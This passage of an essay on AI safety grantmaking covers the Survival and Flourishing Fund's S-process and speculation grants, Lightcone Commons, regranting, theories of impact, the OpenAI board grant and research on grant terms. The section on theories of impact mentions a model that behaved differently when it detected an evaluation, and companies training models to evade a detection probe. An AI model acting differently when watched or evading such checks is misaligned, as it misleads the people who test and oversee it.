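Marginal value functions also show what the recommenders would do with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its simulation with larger budgets and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* to guide other donors. A list of winners and losers couldn't have shown those donors which groups still needed money.

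### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks. Six worked on the Main Track. The three on the Fairness Track gave extra weight to using AI to help people with little power, and the three on the Freedom Track gave extra weight to preventing AI from concentrating authority. SFF also added a simulated recommender, the "synthetic mean", which spends part of the money according to the average of the recommenders' functions. The table also includes the results from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

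| Who directed the money | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $3–10M | $11.8M | $6–12M | $15.0M |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $1–3M | $2.3M | $2–4M | $1.8M |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $1–3M | $3.3M | $2–4M | $14.0M |
| Synthetic mean | – | $1.7M | – | $3.6M |

The synthetic mean directed about a tenth of the money each year. It helps applicants that several people like but nobody puts first, such as the training course in the example. In 2024, it recommended a total of $194,000 for History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society, none of which received a recommendation from a human recommender. In 2025, it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. The synthetic mean is an easy way to correct the S-process's main weakness, and SFF could reasonably let it direct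 a larger share of the money.

In 2024, SFF took a simple average of recommenders' functions, but in 2025 it weighted them so that each recommender had equal influence. It probably made the change because a simple average gives more power to people who write larger numbers.

The tracks were less successful. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, had only two other recommenders with whom to discuss more than 100 applications, which made it hard to divide the work. He found few applications strongly connected to freedom, so he gave those extra credit but still funded whatever seemed best. In 2025 the recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that SFF called the distinctions "less meaningful". Freedom Track recommenders directed $14 million that year, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million.

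Tallinn's trust in particular people seems to have mattered much more than the track labels. In 2024, the average Main Track recommender directed nearly twice as much money as the average Freedom Track recommender, and in 2025 the reverse was true. An applicant's chances could therefore change a lot from one year to the next because Tallinn had changed his mind about the evaluators, even if everyone's opinion of the applicant stayed the same.

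### Speculation grants

A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group that is about to run out of money. SFF therefore gives about 40 people, called speculators, their own budgets for faster grants. Together, these budgets grew from $4 million at the start to about $20 million by early 2025, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A single speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request.

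SFF deducts a speculation grant from the amount recommended for the group in the next round. A group with a $50,000 speculation grant gets another $30,000 if the recommendation is $80,000, and keeps the full $50,000 if the recommendation is only $20,000.

The recommenders' later judgement also affects how much the speculator can grant next time, through what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls "impact futures". In SFF's example, a speculator grants $50,000 from a budget of $200,000. The next round's recommenders judge that this did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides what multiple of the assessed value to add back to speculators' budgets. If he chooses three, she gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000. If he added back only the assessed value, she would have $183,000.

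This lets SFF judge a speculator's choices within months, while the real results might take decades. But the judgment is only another group's opinion. If a speculator backs a project that the recommenders dismiss, her budget shrinks even if she was right, so she can best protect it by predicting what they will favor. SFF lets speculators ignore this incentive, and some seem to. In 2024 speculators gave $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory, and the recommenders later judged that it should have received $32,000. The speculators may have seen something the recommenders missed, or they may have given too much.

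Such large disagreements were unusual. Speculators had given the organisations on the 2024 list about $4.8 million, of which $850,000 exceeded what the round recommended for them. The laboratory accounts for over half of that excess. These totals appear to leave out organisations for which the round recommended nothing, so the true disagreement was probably larger.

SFF's recommenders and speculators are not very independent of each other, either. Six recommenders agreed to let SFF name them in 2024, and four of them are also on its list of speculators. SFF excludes a recommender's scores when it values her own speculation grant, but her friends and colleagues may still share her tastes.

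Speculators also largely control who gets into a round. Only applicants with a speculation grant are sure of consideration, and in 2024 the grant had to be at least $10,000. A recommender can add another application, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Mowshowitz thinks this filter greatly improved the average application. It also means a newcomer usually needs two supporters, a speculator to get in and then a recommender.

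### What applicants learn to do

After SFF's 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, Mowshowitz described what would bring an applicant more money, stressing that he would have preferred a different list. He said applicants did well if they asked for a lot, told a simple story about their impact that fitted causes the recommenders already cared about, and avoided any obvious risk of harm. It also helped to know insiders, though not so well that a recommender had to withdraw over a conflict of interest.

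Applicants could get more money by asking for more, partly because of how the software drew the curves. In 2021 a recommender entered three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar, and how the value fell in between. By default it fell in a straight line. Suppose a recommender treats the amount requested as the last useful dollar, and stops funding when a dollar does half as much good as the first. A group that asks for $200,000 gets $100,000, and one that asks for $1 million gets $500,000. A group that needs $200,000 would therefore have to ask for $400,000 to get it.

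Insiders did well because the recommenders had little time. A recommender could decide in minutes if she already trusted the people behind a project, or knew someone who did, but she might need hours to reach the same confidence about a stranger.

Money was also plentiful in 2021. By Mowshowitz's account, any recommender who controlled all of the money would have handed back a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore needed only one recommender who thought the project was better than saving the money, even if that recommender wasn't passionate about it. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, and they were better. Mowshowitz knew his share wouldn't cover the projects he was most enthusiastic about, so he spent little time on the rest.

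The S-process therefore rewards strong enthusiasm only when money is scarce. When it is plentiful, one person's mild approval is enough, which is a much lower standard than hits-based giving calls for. SFF's $63 million main round in 2026 was more than twice the size it had planned, so the conditions of 2021 may be returning, unless the number of good applications has grown as fast.

SFF has partly fixed the problem with large requests by letting recommenders draw a curve in several straight pieces, so they can give a group's first $100,000 a very high priority and any further money almost none. In 2024, Mowshowitz noticed that many applicants were asking for far more than they had ever spent, much as his earlier post would have led them to do. He marked down requests that seemed too large and rewarded modest ones, and at least one other recommender reacted badly to inflated requests. He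 still guesses that asking for a bit more helps applicants on average.

Insiders still have an advantage. Mowshowitz tried to correct for it in 2024 but doubted that he had done enough. Even promising applicants usually got only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with him, and he was most confident in projects that someone he trusted worked on or vouched for.

In 2025 SFF's software also raised the scores of applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors give too. About 28 percent of the money recommended that year took this form. Matching can usefully reduce a grantee's dependence on Tallinn, but it favours groups that already have other donors or the staff to find some. These groups are rarely the obscure projects that only one recommender would have noticed.

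### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process software, launched a platform in 2026 that adapts the method for many donors and more frequent rounds. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October and a new round every three months.

Evaluators on the platform write a "funding order" and don't have to give scores. The order states which project should get money first, how much it should get before the next project becomes an equally good use of money, and so on down the list. Donors can write a funding order for projects, evaluators or both. A donor who trusts an evaluator can therefore let her funding order guide part of his money and give the rest directly to a few projects.

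When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $1 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $3 million wants to give it up to $150,000. The smaller donor pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger donor pays $75,000. The larger donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

This is fairer than making whoever moves first pay the whole bill, but a donor can still save money by hiding his interest. If the first donor leaves the project off his list, the second pays the full $150,000. The S-process has the same weakness. Mowshowitz noticed in 2021 that recommenders had many opportunities to do this, though he thought they behaved cooperatively. Cooperation may be harder among donors who barely know each other. Donors on Lightcone Commons can see each other's changes and respond before a round ends.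 This helps expose such tactics, but it also gives everyone a reason to wait for others to commit first.

Habryka's platform also drops SFF's separate tracks, its automatic bonus for matching pledges and its requirement for a speculation grant. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so they can stick to the fields they know. This should make their judgements better informed, but an application outside everyone's field may get no serious reading beyond the platform's initial screening.

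The new rounds run every three months and are faster than SFF's, but applicants can still wait longer than three months for an answer. An application that arrived just before the first deadline, 22 August 2026, would get an answer in about two months, while one that arrived a day late would wait about five. For urgent cases, donors can give people budgets to make direct grants. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. The donor decides on any reward beyond that, whereas SFF uses a formula.

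Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on a first round, including the initial reading. An evaluator who directs $1 million would therefore earn $20,000, or at most about $330 an hour, while one who directs $100,000 would earn at most about $33 an hour. Paying evaluators is sensible, since SFF's recommenders were badly short of time. But a percentage fee rewards them for attracting donors, and they lose the fee on any money they advise a donor to save for a later round. A flat fee would avoid this.

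Habryka has a conflict of interest. He leads Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in its 2025 round, and he selects the platform's evaluators, except those whom donors bring themselves. By default everyone on the platform can see each evaluator's funding order, so donors could notice if the evaluators he chose consistently favoured Lightcone, but they would find it harder to notice which evaluators he hadn't invited.

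### Regranting

Donors can delegate more simply by giving budgets to individual regrantors, as the FTX Future Fund did on a large scale before it collapsed in 2022. Manifund's 2025 programme had 13 regrantors and about $2 million, or about $150,000 each on average. Regrantors explain their grants on Manifund's public website, and those who seem to choose well can receive more money to grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators are also regrantors, but their decisions are formally examined afterwards. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that their grants reflect individual judgement and may not fit its long-term vision. In regranting generally, the donor chooses a person and then accepts projects that the donor might have rejected.

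Under regranting, applicants need to convince only one person who understands the work, rather than impress a panel or fit a familiar category. A regrantor can also approach someone who would never have applied. Asking for a huge sum is pointless because the average regrantor's budget is $150,000. But personal connections probably matter even more than in the S-process, since nobody has a duty to read a proposal from a researcher whom none of the 13 regrantors knows.

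Public explanations help limit favouritism, because outsiders can ask why a regrantor funded a friend. They may also make regrantors less candid. A regrantor who thinks a project has a brilliant founder and a weak plan is unlikely to publish criticism of the plan where the founder will read it. Some projects, such as research on biological threats, may be unsafe to describe publicly in detail.

Good regrantors are hard to reward because big successes are rare. A regrantor with $150,000 might make six grants of $25,000. If each has a 5 percent chance of a big success, even an excellent regrantor will have none 74 percent of the time. A donor who refills budgets after a year is mostly judging early signs, such as whether a project has grown or attracted other funders. The donor can also judge the regrantor's written reasons for each grant, which is probably fairer over such a short period but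 favours people who write well.

### Speed, time and independence

| System | Time to a decision | Evaluators' work |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's main rounds | Six to eight months for a round | Skim every application in the round, then three or four meetings of three hours |
| SFF's speculation grants | As little as one week | One speculator can decide |
| Lightcone Commons | About two to five months | At least 40–50 hours at the start and 20–30 hours a round |
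| Manifund's regranting | Whenever a regrantor decides | One regrantor can decide |

Regranting suits small grants that can't wait. A researcher who needs $20,000 to finish a project next month gains nothing from a better decision in six months. SFF's rounds suit larger grants, where a mistake costs more and applicants can plan ahead.

The S-process also takes surprisingly little of evaluators' time. Twelve recommenders who each attend twelve hours of meetings spend 144 hours in them, or one hour for every $130,000 recommended in 2024. They also spent many more hours reading and interviewing. A regrantor who spent five hours on a $25,000 grant would use far more time per dollar. The S-process takes so little time partly because the recommenders investigated so little, so SFF could afford to pay for much more checking. After 2021, Mowshowitz proposed hiring assistants to look into every applicant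 before the recommenders started.

Regrantors can form their views independently, whereas SFF's recommenders talk to each other for hours. Lightcone Commons makes discussion optional, but evaluators can see each other's funding orders by default, so they may copy each other even without talking. Asking evaluators to submit a first version of their funding order before seeing anyone else's would preserve more independence with almost no downside.

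Both systems handle conflicts of interest imperfectly. In SFF's 2021 round, a recommender with a conflict couldn't fund the applicant or join the discussion of the application. Well-connected applicants therefore lost their most likely supporter, though another recommender could step in. Regrantors have no colleague who can step in this way, so if one declines to fund a friend's excellent project, the friend has to start over with someone else.

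### Harmful grants

None of these systems gives one evaluator a reliable way to stop another's harmful grant, so the unilateralist's curse applies to all of them. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of backing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent with 13 regrantors and 87 percent with 40 speculators.

SFF's recommenders can at least object in public. In 2024 two of them disowned a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, and in 2025 two disowned $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio. Both grants stayed on the list. In 2021 an objector could keep a grant off the public list but couldn't stop the payment. The recommenders unanimously gave up the power to hide grants, because they wanted the list to be complete and didn't want silence to look like approval.

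The software doesn't distinguish between a recommender who thinks a project is useless and one who thinks it is dangerous. Suppose Ben in the earlier example thinks each $50,000 for the theory group would do 10 units of harm. The S-process still gives the group $100,000, because Ana's money is hers to direct. Averaging would give it nothing. Mowshowitz suggested after 2021 that recommenders should be able to enter negative numbers that everyone could see. But if those numbers could reduce a grant, a recommender could enter one for a rival's favourite to free up money for her own. He tried to find a formula that prevented this but couldn't.

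Objections can also come from the organisation that runs the process. Habryka complained in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF's managers had become "risk averse and opinionated" about what they allow. He said one recent rule permanently banned anyone who did anything remotely like advocating violence, including telling jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. Habryka runs a competing platform, Lightcone Commons, so he has reason to dwell on SFF's faults, but a vague rule that carries a permanent ban would make most applicants cautious. On his platform, no donor or evaluator can block another's grant. He can still refuse to process a payment, but the donor can then send the money directly.

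SFF could make better use of negative scores by having them trigger a separate review without changing the allocation. If two or more recommenders thought a project was harmful, SFF could ask outside experts about it, as it did for the disputed grants in 2026, and Tallinn could decide after reading their answers. Recommenders would gain little from exaggerating, because a false alarm would send money to their favourites only if the experts and Tallinn agreed with it. The review would have to cover speculation grants before SFF paid them, since a speculator can fund a dangerous project months before any recommender sees it.

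## What use is a theory of impact when the outcome cannot be predicted?

Evaluators who disagree about whether a grant would do harm often agree about the research itself but disagree about who would use it and what those people would do next. A theory of impact is a written, step-by-step account of those expectations. Funders can rarely know whether the steps will happen, so they may reasonably ask whether writing them down is worth the time.

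### From a result to a reduced risk

Suppose a small team asks for $600,000 to improve safety evaluations, the tests that show what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The team wants to build a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model has recognised a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability (research on the inner workings of AI models), describes a model that behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made its test results harder to interpret.

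The team's theory of impact has four links. The probabilities are invented.

| Link | What has to happen | Chance, if the earlier links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The probe works on the most capable models | 40% |
| User | An evaluator runs it on a new model before release | 30% |
| Decision | The company delays or fixes the model because of what the probe finds | 25% |
| Reduced risk | The delay or fix prevents serious harm | 20% |

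A team that likes research can easily stop thinking after the first link in its theory of impact. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should judge their work by what its explanations let people do, as well as by how well they explain a model. On this view, the field has plenty of methods but lacks a shared way to tell whether a result is useful.

### Where the multiplication misleads

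Multiplying the four chances gives 0.6 percent, so a success would have to be worth about 170 times the grant for the funder to break even. These figures are right only if the funder estimated the chance of each link assuming the earlier ones held. It's easy to estimate each link separately instead, which makes the product unreliable because the links share causes.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies take outside testing seriously. If they do, an evaluator has a 50 percent chance of using the probe, and the company then has a 45 percent chance of acting on it. If they don't, the chances are 10 and 5 percent. The averages are still roughly what the table shows (30 and 25 percent), but the chance that both happen is 11.5 percent instead of 7.5, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 0.92 percent.

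Links can also be negatively correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that the next models will be easy to read. The probe works on easy models 70 percent of the time and on hard ones 10 percent. But easy models are rarely dangerous, so stopping one prevents serious harm only 5 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a hard one. The averages still match the table, but the probability of the whole chain falls to 0.26 percent. The same four numbers can therefore give answers that differ by more than a factor of three.

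The chain also leaves out routes to impact that the team didn't list. Other researchers might use the probe to monitor models after release, or a legislator might cite the finding that models recognise tests. If there are five such routes, each with an independent 0.3 percent chance of doing as much good as the listed one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.5 percent, more than twice the listed route's chance. The chain leaves out routes to harm too. A company could train its next model until the probe no longer detected anything, and then release the model with more confidence than it deserved.

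A funder shouldn't rank this project below another because its chain comes to 0.6 percent and the other's to 0.9 percent. The chain is more useful for deciding where to put effort. Doubling the chance that someone uses the probe raises the total as much as doubling the chance that it works, and may be much easier. A few calls to evaluators before the grant would show whether any of them wants the probe.

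### Theory first or people first?

Some funders use a theory to choose their grants. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an essay by an anonymous evaluator on Lightcone Commons, starts from the belief that unaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, with goals they didn't intend) would almost certainly be catastrophic. The essay therefore favours attempts to delay such systems and theoretical work ambitious enough to apply to them. The evaluator is mostly not excited by evaluations, interpretability or AI control.

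The argument against interpretability is that funding it does harm if researchers learn enough about models to make them much more powerful before they learn enough to align them. Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability", which *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes, think partial understanding can already make models safer. The probe would be harmful under the first theory and helpful under the second. The first objection seems weaker against a probe with one narrow use than against the field as a whole, and the essay allows rare exceptions. It also argues that evaluations suffer when models know their situation, which is the problem the probe is meant to solve.

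Applicants can see an explicit theory and critics can attack it, but one false premise affects every grant. The anonymous evaluator puts the combined existential risk from engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, unemployment and cyberattacks in the low tens of percent, but still leaves those problems to others. That is reasonable for someone who mostly makes grants under $50,000 in a field with much larger funders, though it would be reckless for Coefficient Giving.

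Shevin and Johnson (2026) make a different complaint in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, which is that funders rely on such chains too much. They argue that "if we do X, Y results" suits machines, whereas funders are trying to change social systems that adapt and react. A fixed target can become unsuitable soon after everyone agrees to it. They would keep goals as a shared direction that people renegotiate, and would watch what is happening now: whether new ideas and alliances are spreading, people are copying small practices, technical standards are changing and information is reaching different people.

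Shevin and Johnson are right that a plan can stay in use after the conditions it was written for have changed. But their alternative also contains if-then claims, since they expect better relationships to produce better systems. Their signs of movement also don't show whether a change is for the better. New alliances and technical defaults could form around a safety method that gives false reassurance, and a funder who watched only for these signs would count this as progress. Shevin and Johnson concede that theories of change help people define what is in scope and imagine what would be different.

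Other funders choose able people and expect a theory of impact to follow. Even the anonymous evaluator will support highly competent people who are still confused about what to do. This makes sense when the best research direction may not exist yet. But the evaluator admits that such people are hard to identify without a personal connection or a record in another field, so the method favours people the funder already knows. The funder also still needs some theory of impact, because a brilliant researcher without a plan may make AI more powerful.

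Funders who ask for work on set topics have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 research areas and warned that they leaned towards what its evaluators already knew. Open Philanthropy promised to fund some work outside the list but to give priority to work within it. An applicant with an unfamiliar theory therefore has to persuade people who are less able to judge it.

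### What a written theory can still do

Listing the assumptions that would make each grant fail if they were false helps a funder check how widely its money is spread, and it is also useful within a single project. The probe, for example, depends on evaluators being able to look inside the models. Open Philanthropy has warned that outside evaluators already face serious limits on access, and that tighter security will make access harder. If companies let outsiders send questions to a model but not read its internal activity, an outside evaluator couldn't use even a perfect probe.

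The funder can also attach dates and probabilities to the early links. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, has estimated how likely various AI safety projects are to get official bodies or AI companies to adopt their work. It made these estimates for several levels of funding, including none. The difference between the forecasts with and without the money is an estimate of the grant's counterfactual impact.

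The wording of a forecast matters, though. Transluce, which makes tools for analysing AI models' transcripts, would count as a success only if two organisations said publicly and by name that they had used its tools in an official evaluation. FutureSearch noted that many AI companies already use the tools privately and that the obstacle is getting them to say so. That forecast therefore mostly measures whether companies publicly credit the tools they use. For the probe, a private letter from an evaluator should count.

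Finally, the funder and the team can agree in advance which signs would justify continuing. Suppose a probe has a 40 percent chance of success, and the signs appear within six months in 80 percent of probes that will eventually work and 30 percent of those that won't. Seeing the signs raises the chance of success to 64 percent, and not seeing them lowers it to 16 percent. The funder and the team can use the signs to discuss renewal without making them conditions of payment.

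A specimen for the probe might look like this, if work starts in January 2027:

| Link | What would sink it | Forecast | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Each new model recognises tests in a different way | 40% that by the end of 2027 the probe works on two models the team hadn't studied | If it fails on both, stop and publish the failure |
| User | Evaluators can't see inside the models | 12% that by mid-2028 an evaluator has used it before a release | If access is the obstacle, offer the probe to company staff or end the project |
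| Decision | Companies ignore the warnings | 5% that by the end of 2028 a company has delayed, fixed or retested a model because of it | If it has users but no effect, ask them why before renewing |
| Reduced risk | Companies train models to evade the probe | None, because nobody could check it | If this happens, stop promoting the probe and warn its users |

The third forecast is 5 percent instead of the 3 percent that simple multiplication gives, because companies that allow the probe are more likely to act on it. The document fits on a page, and a stranger could use it in 2028 to see which part of the theory had failed.

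### Plans that work in several futures

Planners in fields such as water supply and flood defence have methods for choosing between plans when they don't have probabilities they trust. In robust decision making, they test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it so that it fails less badly. They often measure how badly a plan does by its regret, the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

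In this invented example, a funder scores three plans from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Companies welcome outside tests | Governments require tests | Neither happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the probe for one company | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Train government evaluators | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Build an open probe and train outsiders to use it | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The third plan isn't the best in either of the first two futures, but it never does much worse than the best plan. If the funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that neither future happens, the third plan also has the highest expected score whenever the chance that companies welcome tests is between about 28 and 51 percent. So the funder needs only some confidence that this chance is in that range, not a precise estimate.

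Adaptive pathways add a timetable. The funder starts with a step that keeps several options open and decides which signs will trigger a switch. It might first pay for a probe on publicly available models, then move the money to training government evaluators if a major country passes a testing law. The sign has to come early enough to act on. If training takes a year and the funder waits until the law takes effect, the evaluators will be ready a year late. AI also changes much faster than a river's flood risk, so the funder should check the signs every few months.

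Both methods depend on someone thinking of the important futures, so they offer little protection against outcomes nobody can list. They can also lead to dull choices. A funder that makes hundreds of grants doesn't need each one to do acceptably in every future, because other grants can cover the futures where it does badly. Robustness matters more for a choice the funder can make only once or can't undo.

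Leaving unnecessary guesses out of a plan's goal can make the plan more robust. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, for example, defines transformative AI by the size of its effects rather than its design. A governance team using that definition still has a purpose if the next important systems work quite differently from current ones.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

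These methods help less with sign uncertainty (whether a grant does good or harm), which is the main issue in the dispute over the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the published reasoning for the grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and visit about once a week.

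Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence and relatively little from the money. It thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk if transformative AI came within 20 years. It also argued that nobody can plan well more than ten years ahead, so a close relationship with a leading company would be useful in more futures than any single line of research. This is quite a good argument for robustness, but the plan still depended on the seat continuing to give Open Philanthropy influence, and on OpenAI's growth not doing more harm than that influence could prevent.

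The published case didn't discuss whether the money or the association would speed up AI development. It set questions for later review: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI still led the field, and whether it was a positive force or becoming one. These were sensible questions, but Open Philanthropy didn't give probabilities or say what answer would make it give up the seat. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the people best placed to notice if the partnership was a mistake personal reasons to want it to work.

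Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticised the $30 million grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, pointing out that it was only about 3 percent of what OpenAI expected to have. If so little money bought a seat, he argued, OpenAI must also have been getting the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. If the money did matter, it was helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the danger. A reader objected that OpenAI hardly needed an endorsement because it already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman replied that he was worried that donors a year later would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a safety project.

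Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question "highly debatable". He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to let the funder take part in early decisions.

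Karnofsky eventually left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, was on the board in November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days. Adam D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

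Critics take the reversal of Altman's removal as proof that the grant's influence was worth little when it was needed. Defenders reply that the removal might well have lasted, and the same grant would then look like a success. They have a point, because one result is weak evidence of the odds beforehand. But a board seat whose value depends on winning a single confrontation is much riskier than the partnership Open Philanthropy described.

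Even agreement on the facts might not settle whether the grant was a good one. In a 2023 online discussion, one defender of the grant guessed that altruistically motivated people who joined OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He thought that few of them had joined because of the grant, and that the influence over OpenAI had been worth having. A critic read the same estimate and concluded that the grant was even worse than he had supposed.

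The defenders are probably right that the money changed little. The effects of the endorsement and the board seat are much harder to judge, partly because some of what happened on the board may be confidential. A funder considering a similar deal could at least agree beforehand on what it can publish and what would lead it to leave and explain why.

### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Tallinn faced a similar choice as an investor. He and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round. Tallinn has described his general policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His first reason is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal wouldn't stop them. His second is that he donates more when he is richer. His third is that his donations are more necessary if AI advances quickly, which is when such investments should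 do well.

The argument depends mostly on the first reason. Suppose other investors would have replaced 95 percent of his money, and his stake grows to 20 times what he paid. Each dollar he invests then adds 5 cents to the company and eventually provides $20 for safety grants. The investment does net good unless a dollar of extra AI funding does more harm than $400 of safety grants can undo. If others would have replaced only half of his money, the figure falls to $40.

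This sum leaves out the signal an investment sends. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to appear to approve of its plans. Tallinn says this worry made him hesitate too, and he accepts that it's fair to ask what happens if everyone in his position reasons as he does. But he doesn't find a world in which he had declined "obviously better". He also says that sign uncertainty comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators debate grants.

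Tallinn acknowledges that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so he may not be able to turn them into grants in time if powerful AI arrives very soon. The third reason then counts against his policy, because he may be unable to spend his money in the future where it is most needed. A stock market listing would reduce this problem but not the problem of endorsement. To address endorsement, one critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for.

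## What terms should a grant carry?

Besides agreeing in advance when to stop a project, a funder chooses how long the grant lasts, how large it is, what the grantee may spend it on, which milestones the grantee has to meet, and how much notice to give before the money ends. These choices can change what research grantees do, because people who expect to lose their funding after a failure have good reason to avoid work that might fail.

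### Why tolerate early failure?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) gives a simple model of the problem, in which a researcher works for two periods. In each period, she can use a conventional method with known odds, try a new method with unknown odds, or do very little. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, she learns that it is better than the conventional one.

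In an invented example, a researcher chooses a method in each of two periods. The conventional method succeeds 50 percent of the time. The new method has a 40 percent chance in the first period, and a success raises its chance in the second to 80 percent. If it fails, she goes back to the conventional method. Trying the new method first produces 1.02 successes on average (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5), compared with 1 if she uses the conventional method in both periods.

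If the funder renews her grant only when the first period goes well, she will still choose the conventional method, because it gives her a 50 percent chance of renewal and the new method gives her 40 percent. But if the funder ignores the first period and rewards success in the second, her chance of the reward is 62 percent with the new method and 50 percent with the conventional one.

A researcher with guaranteed pay might do very little, so Manso combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for later success. In Manso's model, threatening to end the grant early discourages laziness but also pushes the researcher towards the conventional method. The funder also has to commit to the arrangement. Stopping payment may look sensible after a failure, but a researcher who expects this will choose safe work from the start.

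*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 379 people. Each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could fine-tune the previous manager's strategy or look for a better location. The groups differed only in how they were paid.

| Payment | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
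| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 rounds if profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of tolerating failure, and compensation restored more than half of that loss. Participants sold imaginary lemonade for an hour, which is very different from pursuing a scientific career, but the experiment is unusually clear evidence that people explore less when an early failure can end their work.

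### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared the institute's investigators with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appointed people, usually for five years at first, while NIH grants paid for specific projects. The institute's first review was lenient, and investigators who lost their appointment got two more years of money while they looked for other support. NIH funding stopped if reviewers refused to renew a grant.

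The study compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The two groups weren't equally accomplished, so the economists estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, so one with a 50 percent chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. They left out 49 scientists who had no close match in the other group.

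Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, of papers in the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent.

The investigators also failed more often. In a simpler comparison, which didn't track changes over time, they published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. They also moved further from their previous subjects. The keywords on their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10 percent less than the prizewinners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. We would expect more successes, more failures and new subjects if the terms had encouraged exploration.

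The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Howard Hughes ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review, but Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that those decisions depended on how many papers or hits a scientist had produced. At the second review, better results did improve the chance of reappointment. This is close to the combination that Manso's theory recommends.

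### Did the terms cause the difference?

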